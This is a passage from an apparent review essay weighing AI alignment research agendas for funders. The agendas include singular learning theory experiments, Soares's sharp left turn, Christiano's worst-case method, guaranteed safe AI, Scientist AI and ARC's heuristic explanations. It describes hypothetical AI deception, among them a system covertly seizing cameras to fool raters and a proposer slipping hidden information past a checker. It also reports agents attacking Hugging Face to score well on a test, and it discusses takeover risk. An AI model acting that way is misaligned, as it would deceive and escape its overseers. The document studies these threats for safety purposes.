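A harder test is to use the theory to change the outcome. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, did this with small networks that judge whether a string of parentheses is correctly formed. One rule, Nested, requires every closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one. A cruder rule, Equal-Count, only requires equal numbers of each. They excluded from the training data every string on which the two rules disagree, such as "))((", so a network could score perfectly with either. They then tested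 each network on the excluded strings, where accuracy near 1 means it learned Nested and accuracy near 0 means it learned Equal-Count.

Wang and Murfet measured how much each training example raised or lowered the λ of each solution across 30 trained networks. Strings that were correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end mainly raised the λ of Nested. Both rules reject these strings, so their labels don't favour either rule. But the theory predicts that adding more of them will push networks towards Equal-Count, and that adding a second set of strings, with nearly equal counts, will push networks towards Nested. Wang and Murfet trained 100 new networks on each version of the data.

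| Training data | Mean accuracy on the missing strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With extra "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With extra "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

The first change worked almost perfectly, and all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. The second moved the average in the right direction, but not for the predicted reason. Wang and Murfet expected the extra strings to raise the λ of Equal-Count, but λ fell for both solutions, and fell further for Nested. They suggest that their calculation may not hold for changes this large, because it assumes tiny changes to the data.

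They also tried the method on the induction circuit of a language model with 3 million parameters. This circuit helps a model continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. When they gave the relevant pieces of text no weight in training, the circuit almost completely failed to form. When they gave those pieces four times the usual weight, it formed sooner.

These are successes for the theory, because the researchers chose the changes from measurements of λ rather than by trial and error. But the method was much better at producing the crude rule than the correct one, which is the one alignment needs. The researchers also knew both rules in advance and had example networks of each, whereas nobody has a comparable pair of honest and deceptive frontier models to measure.

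Both papers come largely from Timaeus, so independent tests are particularly useful. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) reports several on toy networks. Some recovered known relationships between λ and problem difficulty, while others departed from the theory's predictions.

### A funded example: energy-conserving optimisers

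One Alignment Project grant tries to make training predictable from the start. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on Energy Conserving Descent, a method that Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca. It is an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of the many possible solutions they will reach. As the UK AI Security Institute describes the project, it is meant to help safety in four steps:

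1. The new optimiser follows a known probability distribution, so researchers should be able to work out in advance which kinds of solution it is likely to reach.
2. The team tests whether it works at a meaningful scale. This includes a change to the attention blocks of a transformer, the design behind most language models, that may make training faster and the model better.
3. If the predictions hold, the team examines whether it can influence the outcome as well as anticipate it.
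4. Developers could then steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones.

Like the free-energy formula, the fourth step addresses the worry that training may favour a simple but misaligned solution. It is the least certain step because developers could know the distribution over parameters without knowing which parameters are aligned. To steer towards alignment, they would first need a measurable property that separates aligned solutions from misaligned ones. Complexity alone is not enough, since a complex solution can also be misaligned.

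### Whether breakthroughs can be planned

Silverstein and Ganguli can at least explain how their work could lead to safer models. Much basic research comes with no such explanation, and Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks it would be a mistake to demand one. He was responding to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team now judges its work by proxy tasks. For the most important breakthroughs, Ngo wrote, "it's nearly impossible to identify a theory of change for them in advance". Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had developed the theories. If they had considered only plans likely to succeed within ten years, they might never have started.

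Ngo also criticised several of the enablers that other funders favour. He thinks that much work on evaluations and on Hubinger's models of misalignment mainly produces evidence to persuade politicians and is not even meant to make models more aligned. He wants more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He says that relying on engineering means relying on luck, but does not claim that disaster is certain without this research.

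*In Defense of Curiosity*, a post by the computer scientist David Bau (2025), argues for open-ended research using the example of Galileo. The Venetian senators valued Galileo's telescope because it showed ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. When a reader objected that Galileo was seeking evidence in a serious scientific dispute rather than being idly curious, Bau agreed and revised the post. The example therefore supports research that has a clear question but no obvious application. It also supports funding tools, since Galileo depended on glass and lenses that craftsmen had perfected for spectacles.

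Newton, Darwin and Galileo are famous because they succeeded. Their work shows that open-ended research can produce enormously valuable results, but a funder also needs to know how often it does, and can't learn that from a list of successes.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to Ngo that the "vast, vast majority" of the world's progress is incremental. He thinks methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could be what prevents a catastrophe, even if nobody can be sure beforehand. If the outcome could still go either way, he argued, many different improvements should help. Another commenter agreed that incremental work could greatly reduce the risk, and thought the search for a new paradigm might achieve even more or waste a lot of time.

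Shah and Ngo disagree mainly about whether incremental work helps on balance. Shah accepts that any particular community in AI safety has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but he expects the communities together to do substantial good. Ngo doubts that even a broad collection of such projects reliably helps.

The interpretability team agreed that some of the field should follow its curiosity, but expected that too many researchers already do, because they enjoy it. This is compatible with Ngo's history of science, because an additional researcher could do more good elsewhere even if most great discoveries come from open-ended research. But the team did not measure how much curiosity-driven work there is, so its claim about additional researchers is a judgement.

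Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for early work on cryptocurrency, wrote that curiosity mainly drove the AI progress that created the danger, until commercial motives took over in recent years. He would hesitate to encourage more curiosity, even among safety researchers, because people who follow their interests can overlook problems that are hard to recognise and end up doing harm.

Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand thought, and that the field set this aside when it began pursuing measurable performance with ever larger networks. He attributed the danger to too little science, but admitted that it is easy to fit such a story to events after the fact. A commenter on *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies* finds the same idea strange, since researchers now have working systems to study and previously had almost none. Dai's objection is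 also hard to define away, because a researcher cannot tell beforehand whether a discovery about intelligence will mostly help people control AI systems or build stronger ones.

### Whether theory will arrive in time

Google DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values results within two to five, in case highly capable AI arrives that soon. Theory has a poor record on that timescale. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that, after decades of effort, understanding remains primitive and theory plays little part in everyday practice. The experiments by Wang and Murfet used models thousands of times smaller than current frontier systems, and some methods of estimating λ need many passes over the data to produce a stable estimate.

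One reply is that a theory can be useful before it is complete. The best evidence concerns the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The best learning rate usually changes with the size of the network, and searching for it on a very large model takes a lot of compute. Theorists studied what happens as networks become infinitely wide and found a way to scale the settings so that the best learning rate stays nearly the same. Developers can now find it on a small model and use it on a large one. Simon and colleagues note that the theory does not yet fully explain why this works so well at realistic sizes.

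Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who works on alignment, gives another reply. Since nobody knows how AI will develop or which knowledge will matter, he thinks researchers should try to understand more things and use what they learn to build better models later, instead of trying to solve alignment from end to end. He also thinks the field already understands far more than it did a few years ago. If so, that is a reason to expect some of the knowledge to be useful, but not to expect it before people need it. One reader of the Google DeepMind post suggested that if there is too little time for the research, people should work on getting more time, but theory would then depend on a political effort that theorists do not control.

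Others doubt that deep understanding is necessary. The Google DeepMind team points out that Anthropic researchers partly suppressed a model's awareness of being tested with only a very incomplete understanding of it. This is good evidence that researchers can make progress on some safety problems without a theory. It is weaker evidence about models that may have learned to hide their goals, because researchers might not know what to suppress.

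The objection is strongest against funding a complete theory in the hope of using it within a few years. It is weaker against projects that produce a prediction researchers can soon check, as the parentheses experiment did.

### Whether theory speeds up capabilities

The learning-rate result is also the clearest case of a capability spillover, in which research that might help safety makes AI systems more powerful or cheaper to build. It saves money for any company that trains large models, whether or not the company cares about safety. Simon and colleagues present such gains as a reason to pursue the theory, and list faster training and better performance for the same computing power among its goals.

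*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* also reports that the discovery of induction heads, the parts of a network that form the induction circuit, led to better versions of a rival to the transformer, and that a finding about how image models store information improved those models. The essay uses these cases to argue that interpretability is useful, but the more convincing they are, the more reason a safety funder has to worry about spillovers.

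Some defenders of interpretability expected it to bring large safety benefits well before it sped up capabilities. The examples make that order less certain, but they do not show that the capability gains were large compared with those companies got from building bigger models. Another defence is that companies already have a strong incentive to look for cheaper training methods, so they would probably have found many of the same improvements a little later. They have less reason to study which of two equally accurate solutions a model has learned, so a grant for that question is more likely to produce knowledge that would not otherwise exist.

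This favours theory about which solution a network learns over theory about how fast it trains. Even then, the knowledge can serve either purpose. Wang and Murfet used the same method to push networks towards the correct rule and towards the crude one. Some projects also combine the two kinds of theory. The Stanford team hopes that its change to the attention blocks will speed up training. If it does but the steering fails, the grant will have helped capabilities and done little for alignment.

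## The case for research aimed at complete solutions

Supporters of research aimed at complete solutions think too few people are trying to work out how to build an aligned system. A theory of deep learning might explain which solution a network learns, and a shared test might show that a method fails, but somebody would still have to do that work. Supporters also argue that partial results may not add up to safety, because they can all leave out the same piece. A researcher who works backwards from the whole problem is more likely to notice that piece.

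Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, made this case in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He took about a dozen plans and asked whether each would solve the central problem if it achieved its own goals. He concluded that most would not, and compared alignment to a field full of contingency plans in which nobody is working on a Plan A.

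### The difficulty that Soares thinks most plans avoid

Soares expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI system's abilities start to generalise to many new fields at once but its alignment does not. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and human appetites served that end well enough until people became capable enough to invent birth control. In the same way, a system might behave well in every situation its developers train it on but pursue something else once it becomes far more capable.

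He would count it as an enormous advance if anyone could build a highly capable system that reliably made as much diamond as possible. The goal is useless but easy to define, and nobody knows how to make a system keep even that goal through the turn. A plan to make AI truthful therefore assumes a solution to that problem and adds a harder one, since truth is much more difficult to define than diamond.

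He gives more detail in his reply to a plan called eliciting latent knowledge. The plan trains a second network alongside the main model to report what the main model knows. Developers can use its reports to detect when the model starts to consider deception, and then train the deception away. Soares sees two ways for this to fail. First, the model's new abilities might not come from training, much as human technology accumulated in culture rather than in genes. More training might then not fix the problem quickly enough. Second, the model might begin to think in concepts that the second network cannot decode. He compares this to a scientist who has learned to read the visual cortex of mammals as they evolve, and suddenly has to interpret a primate's thoughts about topology. If the second network becomes capable enough to keep up, developers have to keep it honest through the same change.

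Soares warned that he was probably misrepresenting some of the plans, and most of his dialogues are with imagined versions of their supporters. One imagined critic replies that natural selection never tried to align humans with its goal, whereas developers can look for bad behaviour and correct it. Another points out that each training step teaches a model something about what its developers want as well as how to get it. Soares answers that many of the gains in ability will come from outside training, but he does not show this. He also expects little further evidence before the turn happens, which makes his claim hard to test. A funder who accepts the claim should give less weight to the feedback argument for evaluations, because tests on today's models would reveal little about what comes later.

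He also wants more research on interpretability, an enabler he expects to act as a "force-multiplier" for some other plan that tackles the hard problem. Interpretability research is worth much less if nobody is working on such a plan.

He also does not ask a funder to find the one agenda that will work. He doubted the main hypothesis behind John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, which is that very different minds will arrive at many of the same concepts because the world makes those concepts useful. But he counted the work as a real attempt, because it would solve a large part of the problem if the hypothesis were true. A hundred such attempts that did not depend on each other would give him some hope. If each had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

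Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a sharp left turn. In *returning to arc* (2026), which explains why he has gone back to run it, he puts the chance that existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20–30%. He thinks ordinary scaling could be enough to cause this. AI agents have already attacked the company Hugging Face to score well in a test, and he sees no conceptual difference between that and a more capable model trying to take over a government for the same reason.

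Christiano divides most current alignment research into attempts to influence how training generalises, attempts to prevent or block malicious behaviour, and attempts to detect misalignment. The methods in the first group could all fail because very capable models may learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers set it up. Those in the second could all fail once people cannot recognise a harmful action even when someone points it out. Detection helps only if there is something effective to do next. The hedging argument for shared tools is weakest when agendas succeed or fail together, and Christiano thinks many of today's agendas are close to that case. If he is right, a proposal that relies on none of the same assumptions would be a better hedge than a tool that slightly improves all of them.

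### Why more researchers may not make up for lost time

Soares also argues that some alignment research has to be done in sequence, so twice as many researchers would not finish it in half the time. People can observe the behaviour of existing models in parallel, but developing the right concepts for thinking about minds may take a researcher years of uninterrupted thought, and each idea may depend on the one before.

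He illustrates this with a toy calculation in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that many people can do at once. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If it arrives two years sooner, the work fails, even if the field has completed all 900 of the parallel person-years in exchange. He therefore rejects the defence that a project is good on balance when it advances alignment more than it advances capabilities, because the project may still reduce the time available for the work that extra people can't speed up.

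The argument gives funders a reason to start slow conceptual work early, since more money later cannot make up for lost time. It also makes such work a poor choice if very little time is left. In 2022, Soares thought that the theoretical research at MIRI he most respected would take about a century at its recent pace, though he hoped that early breakthroughs or having fifty researchers instead of a handful might shorten that.

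Estimates of how much alignment research must be done serially are guesses based on the history of mathematics and physics, and some ambitious work is easier to divide among researchers than the toy calculation suggests. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), for example, needs a separate algorithm for each kind of network. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of ARC's researchers, calls this part of the work extremely parallelisable and suitable for academics in different fields. The post also describes other parts that still lack a single well-understood example, and more staff might not help much with those.

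### Looking for the worst case

*My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) describes a way to work backwards. Christiano proposes an algorithm for training an AI system, then tries to tell a plausible story in which the system deliberately deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he changes the algorithm or replaces it. The story only has to be consistent with what he knows about the world, so he doesn't ask how likely it is.

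This is a much higher standard than working well on today's models, but he gives three reasons why it could make research easier. First, thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice. Second, researchers can use simple imaginary cases, since the algorithm should work there too. Third, an algorithm that passes these tests has a good chance of working on future systems whose design nobody can predict.

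The post follows three proposals through this process:

| Proposal | How it is meant to work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | The AI predicts what cameras will show after each plan, and people rate the predicted videos | The AI finds a plan that secretly takes over the cameras and shows people a pleasant fiction |
| Iterated amplification | AI assistants help people to spot consequences they would have missed | The AI has learned facts, such as what a distant computer is doing, that no assistant can extract |
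| Imitative generalisation | Training searches only for models of the world that people can understand with help | The model describes the world in very low-level terms, and nothing in training rewards it for explaining how those relate to what people care about |

Christiano designs each proposal to fix the failure of the one before, and he scrutinises the stories as closely as the algorithms. In his first version of the third story, the AI simulated the world atom by atom. He realised that this was impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But he found that the problem remained if the AI used a less detailed model that was still unfamiliar to people, so he kept the story and went back to looking for a better algorithm.

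Christiano considers networks that simulate atoms, though real networks do not, because he thinks a method that fails on simple forms of reasoning is unlikely to succeed on complicated ones. He has seen no alignment proposal that relies on complexity to work. In 2021 he gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding an algorithm for which he could not tell a plausible story of failure. Even a failed search might usefully produce a clear account of a situation in which misalignment seems unavoidable.

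He did not present this as a substitute for experiments. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was available, in which case only empirical work would matter. Even if theory succeeded, he expected the applied work afterwards to cost far more. Someone would have to measure how much slower the safe algorithm was, collect the data and look for failures nobody had imagined.

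### Guaranteed safe AI

Three current proposals address the whole alignment problem. Guaranteed safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues described in 2024, borrows from the way engineers certify critical software and has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that, if the world model is right, the system will meet the specification or has at most a small probability of failing to meet it.

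For an AI system that balances an electricity grid, the world model would contain equations for supply, demand and equipment behaviour. The specification might require the grid's frequency to stay within set limits. The verifier would check a proof that the chance of the frequency leaving those limits in a year is below one in a million. Operators would not have to trust the AI or understand how it reached its decisions, because a simple program can check even a proof that was very hard to find.

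The guarantee depends on the accuracy of its world model. If the proof limits the risk to p when the model is right, and there is a probability q that the model is wrong in a way that matters, the total risk could be as high as p + q. With p at one in a million and q at 1%, that upper limit is about 1%, and a better proof would barely lower it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes this its main criticism of the proposal, since an accurate world model is hardest to get in open and changing environments. Engineers can describe a grid well, but nobody has a comparable model of an AI system that advises a government or negotiates with people.

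A second difficulty is proving properties of neural networks. Großmann cites results showing that checking even simple properties of common networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A 2026 result puts the problem in an even harder class for one idealised kind of transformer. Guaranteed safe AI can partly avoid this difficulty by verifying each plan a large model proposes, or a simpler controller, instead of the model itself, but the plan must then be simple enough to check.

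ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI is the largest programme built on this approach. Given that funding, it has more obvious needs than money, namely languages in which specialists can write world models and specifications, and ways to produce proofs with less effort.

### Scientist AI

Scientist AI, a system from Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero, is meant to provide useful knowledge without having goals of its own. The UK AI Security Institute describes two main components of Scientist AI's design. The first tracks where each piece of web data came from and how trustworthy it is. An ordinary language model learns from human writing, including lies, boasts and threats, and may learn to behave the same way. If the training data marks a sentence as a person's claim, the model can learn that people make such claims without itself adopting them.

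The second component splits reasoning between a part that proposes hypotheses and a part that checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the argument. LawZero trains the checking part to have little agency, on the theory that a system without goals of its own has no reason to deceive anyone. If a company asked whether a new drug was safe, one part might propose that it damages the liver in patients with a certain condition, and the other would judge how well the evidence supports that, without any stake in whether the company sells the drug.

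Christiano's method helps identify possible weaknesses. The part that proposes hypotheses has to be inventive, so it may have to plan. Because training rewards it when the checker accepts its proposals, it could learn to write persuasive but wrong arguments. The two parts communicate in ordinary language, which would help people notice crude attempts, but a natural-sounding message can still carry information that people miss. Soares's question about truthful AI also applies to LawZero, which has to explain why a checker with little agency would stay that way as it became much more capable, and why it would still be useful to customers who want agents that act for them.

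When the Institute announced the Alignment Project's grant, it described Scientist AI as work that explores design choices and lays groundwork, and it reported no experimental results. To test the design, LawZero would need data with reliable records of its origin, and questions with known answers on which a dishonest argument is hard to refute. Those questions would be similar to the dataset that the Alignment Project has requested for research on debate. Model organisms could also help, because researchers could replace the proposing part with a model trained to deceive and see whether the checker detected the deception.

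### Heuristic explanations

ARC wants to predict how a network will behave from its parameters, instead of running it many times and watching. Its explanations are heuristic, which means that they use reasonable assumptions where a mathematician would require proof. The plan has four steps:

1. Watch the network during training and record structure as it forms.
2. Give that record to an estimator, an algorithm that calculates properties of the network's behaviour from its parameters.
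3. Use the estimator to calculate the probability that the model does something catastrophic on the inputs it is likely to meet.
4. Train the model to reduce that probability.

Ordinary testing cannot do the third step when catastrophes are rare. *Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center (ARC), 2025) gives a simple example in which an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so testing a billion inputs a second would take about 32 years, on average, to find one. Someone who knew about the three conditions could instead estimate the probability of each and multiply them, which takes about 3 million tests. Real networks will have far more complicated structure, and ARC does not expect people to understand it. The explanation could be as large as the network, and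 only the estimator has to be able to use it.

ARC requires the estimator to be mechanistic. It hasn't formally defined the word, but the main rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. For example, a network might take 20-bit inputs and output 1 on all 100 inputs someone has tried, even though everything known about its structure suggests an average output of 0. Random sampling gives an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator counts only those 100 cases, so its estimate is 100 divided by 2²⁰, or about 0.0001. If the network does output 1 everywhere, the estimator must be given the reason before it can produce an estimate of 1. This caution is appropriate for a model that might behave well only on the inputs people check, though it looks perverse for an ordinary network.

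Such caution is useful only if the estimates are accurate. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a mechanistic estimator given a short explanation of the network can always do at least as well as sampling in roughly the same computing time. Sampling with N random runs has an average squared error of σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of the network's output. An explanation could simply contain the answer, so ARC requires the estimator to answer questions chosen at random. A stronger version of the principle requires that finding the explanation take no longer, up to a constant factor, than training the network. If it took equally long, training and explaining a network would take twice as long as training alone.

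The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has had its best results so far on untrained networks. Its leading algorithm estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron (one of the simplest kinds of neural network) with random parameters. It starts from the mean, variance and other statistics of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. On average over random networks, it is more efficient than sampling. In 2025, ARC also reported progress on trained networks with only two layers. According to a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, the team had previously found that methods using a model's internals could beat naive sampling. It then moved to simpler, random networks to develop the theory. ARC is now inviting outsiders to improve its algorithms through a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

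Most of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) plan is still missing. According to ARC's post on its overall research, it has no complete way to describe the structure that training creates, and does not fully understand even one non-trivial example. It has spent very little time on realistic inputs and has barely considered which behaviour to reward, which the post calls the most neglected part of the agenda. The plan also includes an optional tool to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reason, but ARC cannot yet say how it would work.

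Christiano divides the agenda into two bets. He thinks the first, that everything a network does has an explanation of this kind, is very likely to be right. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and estimates that its work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. A 10% chance of halving a 20% risk would reduce it by one percentage point on average. His estimate may be lower because success would reduce the risk by less than half, or because others might succeed without ARC. These are one person's judgements about an organisation he runs, and he published them while recruiting for it.

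### How far the two options compete

All three proposals need things that other researchers could also use:

| Proposal | Main gap | Enablers that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI | Accurate world models outside well-understood systems | Proof software, modelling languages, libraries of specifications |
| Scientist AI | Evidence that the checker stays accurate and without goals as it improves | Data with known origins, hard questions with known answers, deceptive model organisms |
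| Heuristic explanations | A way to find and record the structure that training creates | Small networks with complete training records, detectors for catastrophic outputs, computing power |

The enablers that would help this research are mostly different from the ones funders already support. For example, ARC and Timaeus would both benefit from a public collection of small trained networks with every stage of their training saved. ARC's plan also assumes that someone can build a detector for catastrophic outputs, and better evaluations would help with that.

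The two kinds of grant compete for money and even more for people, because someone who spends three years on evaluation software isn't spending them on a new alignment algorithm. But each kind can make the other more useful. Toolmakers can learn from a complete proposal what to build, and without the tool the proposal may never be implemented.

Even Christiano does not want most of the field to do his kind of research. He now thinks he underrated scientific understanding in 2016. He thinks it should make up the large majority of alignment work, with a little effort going to the most promising new methods. He argues that those few projects deserve more support than they get.

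### Who can do the work and who can judge it

Few researchers can do this kind of work. In 2022, Soares counted between three and six people working on the sort of theory he had in mind at MIRI. ARC has still not worked out which behaviour to reward, partly because doing so requires deep knowledge of both its own methods and the wider field. Money alone will not produce such people quickly. However, Soares thought the shortage came partly from newcomers choosing other problems, and Wentworth thinks researchers drift towards problems where progress is easy. If that is right, grants that fund people securely for several years to work on a hard problem could increase the number who try.

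A more serious problem is that funders may be unable to tell a promising complete solution from a hopeless one. Soares himself doubts that officials could tell real solutions from bad ones, and a grant committee may do no better. Christiano's method partly addresses this. A reviewer who could not have invented an algorithm may still find a plausible story in which it fails, and can ask how the applicant would respond. The reviewer can also ask which parts are missing and what result would make the applicant give up. Christiano expects that if ARC's approach is wrong, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. ARC would regard continued failure to find good toy examples of structure as "a huge red flag". A funder could release money in stages as a project passes tests of this kind.

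This works less well for a proposal that is still too vague for anyone to show how it would fail. Christiano's rule is to add detail until either the algorithm breaks or someone can implement it, and a small grant for that work would cost much less than funding a whole programme.

### The lack of a demonstration on a frontier model

Nobody appears to have shown that any of these three proposals can align a frontier model, one of the most capable systems of its day. ARC acknowledges that it is far from this goal. Christiano notes that he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves random maths problems but cannot predict the rate by analysing the network. Predicting catastrophic behaviour would be far harder. Scientist AI is still under development, and guaranteed safe AI has no world model for the open-ended tasks that people give frontier models.

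Supporters can reply that existing methods are also untested on the broadly superhuman systems that worry Soares and Christiano, since the frontier models developers use them on are not yet that capable. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* accepts that production models have already shown serious misalignment, but argues that the cases so far are the easy version of the problem. On this view, success with today's models is weak evidence that the same methods will work on the hard version.

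The reply shows that existing methods may fail, but not that the alternatives would succeed. Methods in use have at least held up to some testing on real systems. A funder should therefore treat a complete solution at this stage as a long shot and ask for evidence at the next larger scale. For ARC, that would be an estimator that beats sampling on a small trained transformer.

### Whether a complete solution is possible

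Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, thinks the whole aim is mistaken. He claims that alignment has no well-defined target, that nobody could guarantee it even with a target, and that it would not make society safe.

On the target, he points out that people's values conflict and change, and that AI systems may change them. If most people talk to AI systems every day, their views on how much freedom the systems should have may shift, and developers would then judge the systems by a standard the systems had helped to set. ARC acknowledges this gap in its plan. But a system does not need a complete theory of human values to accept correction and leave hard questions to people. Soares thinks this more limited aim is plausibly much easier, though he does not think anyone knows how to achieve it.

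The claim about guarantees relies mainly on computer science results showing that no general procedure can decide, for every sufficiently powerful program, whether it has a given safety property. Großmann accepts that these are worst-case results and that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. Developers also need only one useful system that they can check, rather than a procedure that works on every possible program, and they can design that system with checking in mind.

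ARC takes the worst case seriously for a related reason. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except what it does. If a network's parameters were scrambled like that, inspecting them after training would be hopeless. ARC therefore proposes watching the parameters as they form. We don't know whether training always leaves a usable record, and the impossibility results do not settle the question.

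Großmann's argument about rare failures is stronger. A model that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times in a billion uses, and a single failure could spread if the system can copy itself. This counts against any method that is only good on average. It also supports ARC's focus on probabilities too small to measure by testing.

Finally, he claims that aligned systems can still cause harm together. In one experiment he cites, organisations of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethical criteria, even though developers had trained the underlying models to follow the same written principles. He concedes that none of the studies he cites established that the individual agents were fully aligned. Even so, a method that aligned every system with its user would not stop users from competing in ways that hurt everyone else.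 Soares agrees that solving the problem he considers central is necessary but not sufficient.

Großmann still values alignment research as a way to control risk. He advises spending money now on reducing harm and making institutions more resilient, instead of waiting for a final solution. This is an argument against making everything depend on a complete solution, which neither Soares nor Christiano proposes. It has less force against funding a few long shots, provided that funders do not use them as a reason to delay other precautions.

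## Why enabling work may drift from safety, and the case for measurable tasks

Funders find complete solutions hard to judge because nobody can yet test one on a frontier model. Enablers are easier to judge because the maker of a tool can count its users, the papers that cite it and the points it adds to a benchmark score. Critics see a danger in this because employers and funders reward these visible results, which don't measure safety and can grow for years while AI systems become no safer.

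Enabling work can drift from safety even when everyone involved is careful and sincere. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained language models to find mistakes in ChatGPT's answers, so that people could supervise work they cannot easily check themselves. These models also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated flawless. Any AI company would like cleaner training data, whether or not it cares about alignment, so a tool like this could gain many users without making any model safer, and a funder who looked only at the number of users would call the grant a success.

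Academic careers add to the pressure. The AI researcher Leo Gao, in *leogao's Shortform*, points out that people who settle into a niche can publish much faster because they already have working code and know the easiest way to get enough results for an acceptable paper. Their students can use the same recipe to finish a doctorate sooner. Each paper may be sound, but researchers have a reason to keep using the recipe even after the safety question behind it has stopped mattering.

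### Wentworth's selection model

John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) describes how a whole field could drift in this way. In his example, two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each spend a few months on a problem. Alice chooses eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. She learns why it is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob chooses debate between AI systems. He gets small results and feels he is making progress, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob is no closer to solving any problem that is likely to decide whether alignment succeeds, but Bob's results are easy to see and their effect on humanity's survival is very hard to measure.

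To illustrate how strong this selection could be with invented numbers, suppose 50 people start on easy problems and 50 on hard ones, and each year funders renew 80% of the first group and 30% of the second. After three years, about 26 people remain on easy problems and one on a hard problem, so 95% of the field works on easy problems. If funders instead renewed 60% of the people on hard problems each year, about 11 of them would remain, and the share working on easy problems would be 70%.

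Wentworth thinks people also choose their own problems badly. When they see how deep a difficulty goes and have no idea where to start, they turn back to something easier and then find a justification. A common one is that the easier problem will yield useful marginal progress, which many people who build enablers also claim about their work. He adds that a company racing to build advanced AI will tend to adopt whichever expert's view of safety is most compatible with racing, which matters to anyone who relies on company money for outside research.

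Wentworth's model explains how drift could happen, but a funder can't use it to tell whether drift has happened. Wentworth acknowledges that he assumes most of the field works on the wrong problems, and he refers readers elsewhere for the arguments, including to Soares's criticism of existing plans. He also accepts that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. In that case, selection would still fill the field with people like Bob, but that wouldn't be a problem.

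A later review of Wentworth's post objects that much of what he condemns is correct prioritisation. A problem can be ten times as important as another and still be the worse choice if an extra year of work is fifty times less likely to make progress on it. Soares's argument about serial research counts in favour of the harder problem, since a hard problem that takes decades needs people to start before progress looks likely.

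Gao replied to Wentworth that most work in most fields is poor, often because of the same bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. He compared alignment with research on making AI more capable. He estimated that at least 90% of the papers at a leading machine learning conference do nothing to bring general AI closer, yet the field advances alarmingly fast. Critics long dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching, and many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model that now looks like an important step. Wentworth answered that alignment suffers less from the amount of bad work than from bad work getting the most attention. Gao said the same had been true of capabilities research.

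The comparison is encouraging only up to a point. Researchers who doubted that bigger networks would work could eventually watch them write essays and solve problems. Nobody can similarly check whether a method aligns systems that do not exist yet, so alignment research could follow the wrong idea for much longer before anyone noticed.

Wentworth thinks some enablers are more prone to drift than others. In the discussion after his post, he called model organisms and scalable oversight, at least as currently practised, basically useless for aligning AI that is much smarter than people. But he thought interpretability might be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as much time as it seems likely to get, and he considered singular learning theory a useful direction. Another participant complained that critics like Wentworth rarely engage with the details of the work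 they dismiss, so the people doing it cannot learn from the criticism. Funders cannot learn from it either, and would do better to look at what happened to particular tools.

### The sparse autoencoder episode

Wentworth treats interpretability more kindly than any other field, but it also has one of the clearest examples of a measure that rose without showing whether a tool was useful. Many researchers hoped that tool, the sparse autoencoder, would let them read the internal activity of any language model.

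As a model processes text, each layer represents each word or part of a word as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. A single number rarely corresponds to a concept. Researchers suspect that models fit in more concepts than they have numbers by giving each concept its own direction, which is a particular mixture of the numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into a longer list f, in which most entries are zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining entry by a direction and adds up the results, which gives x̂, an approximation of x. In the standard version, training minimises

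‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

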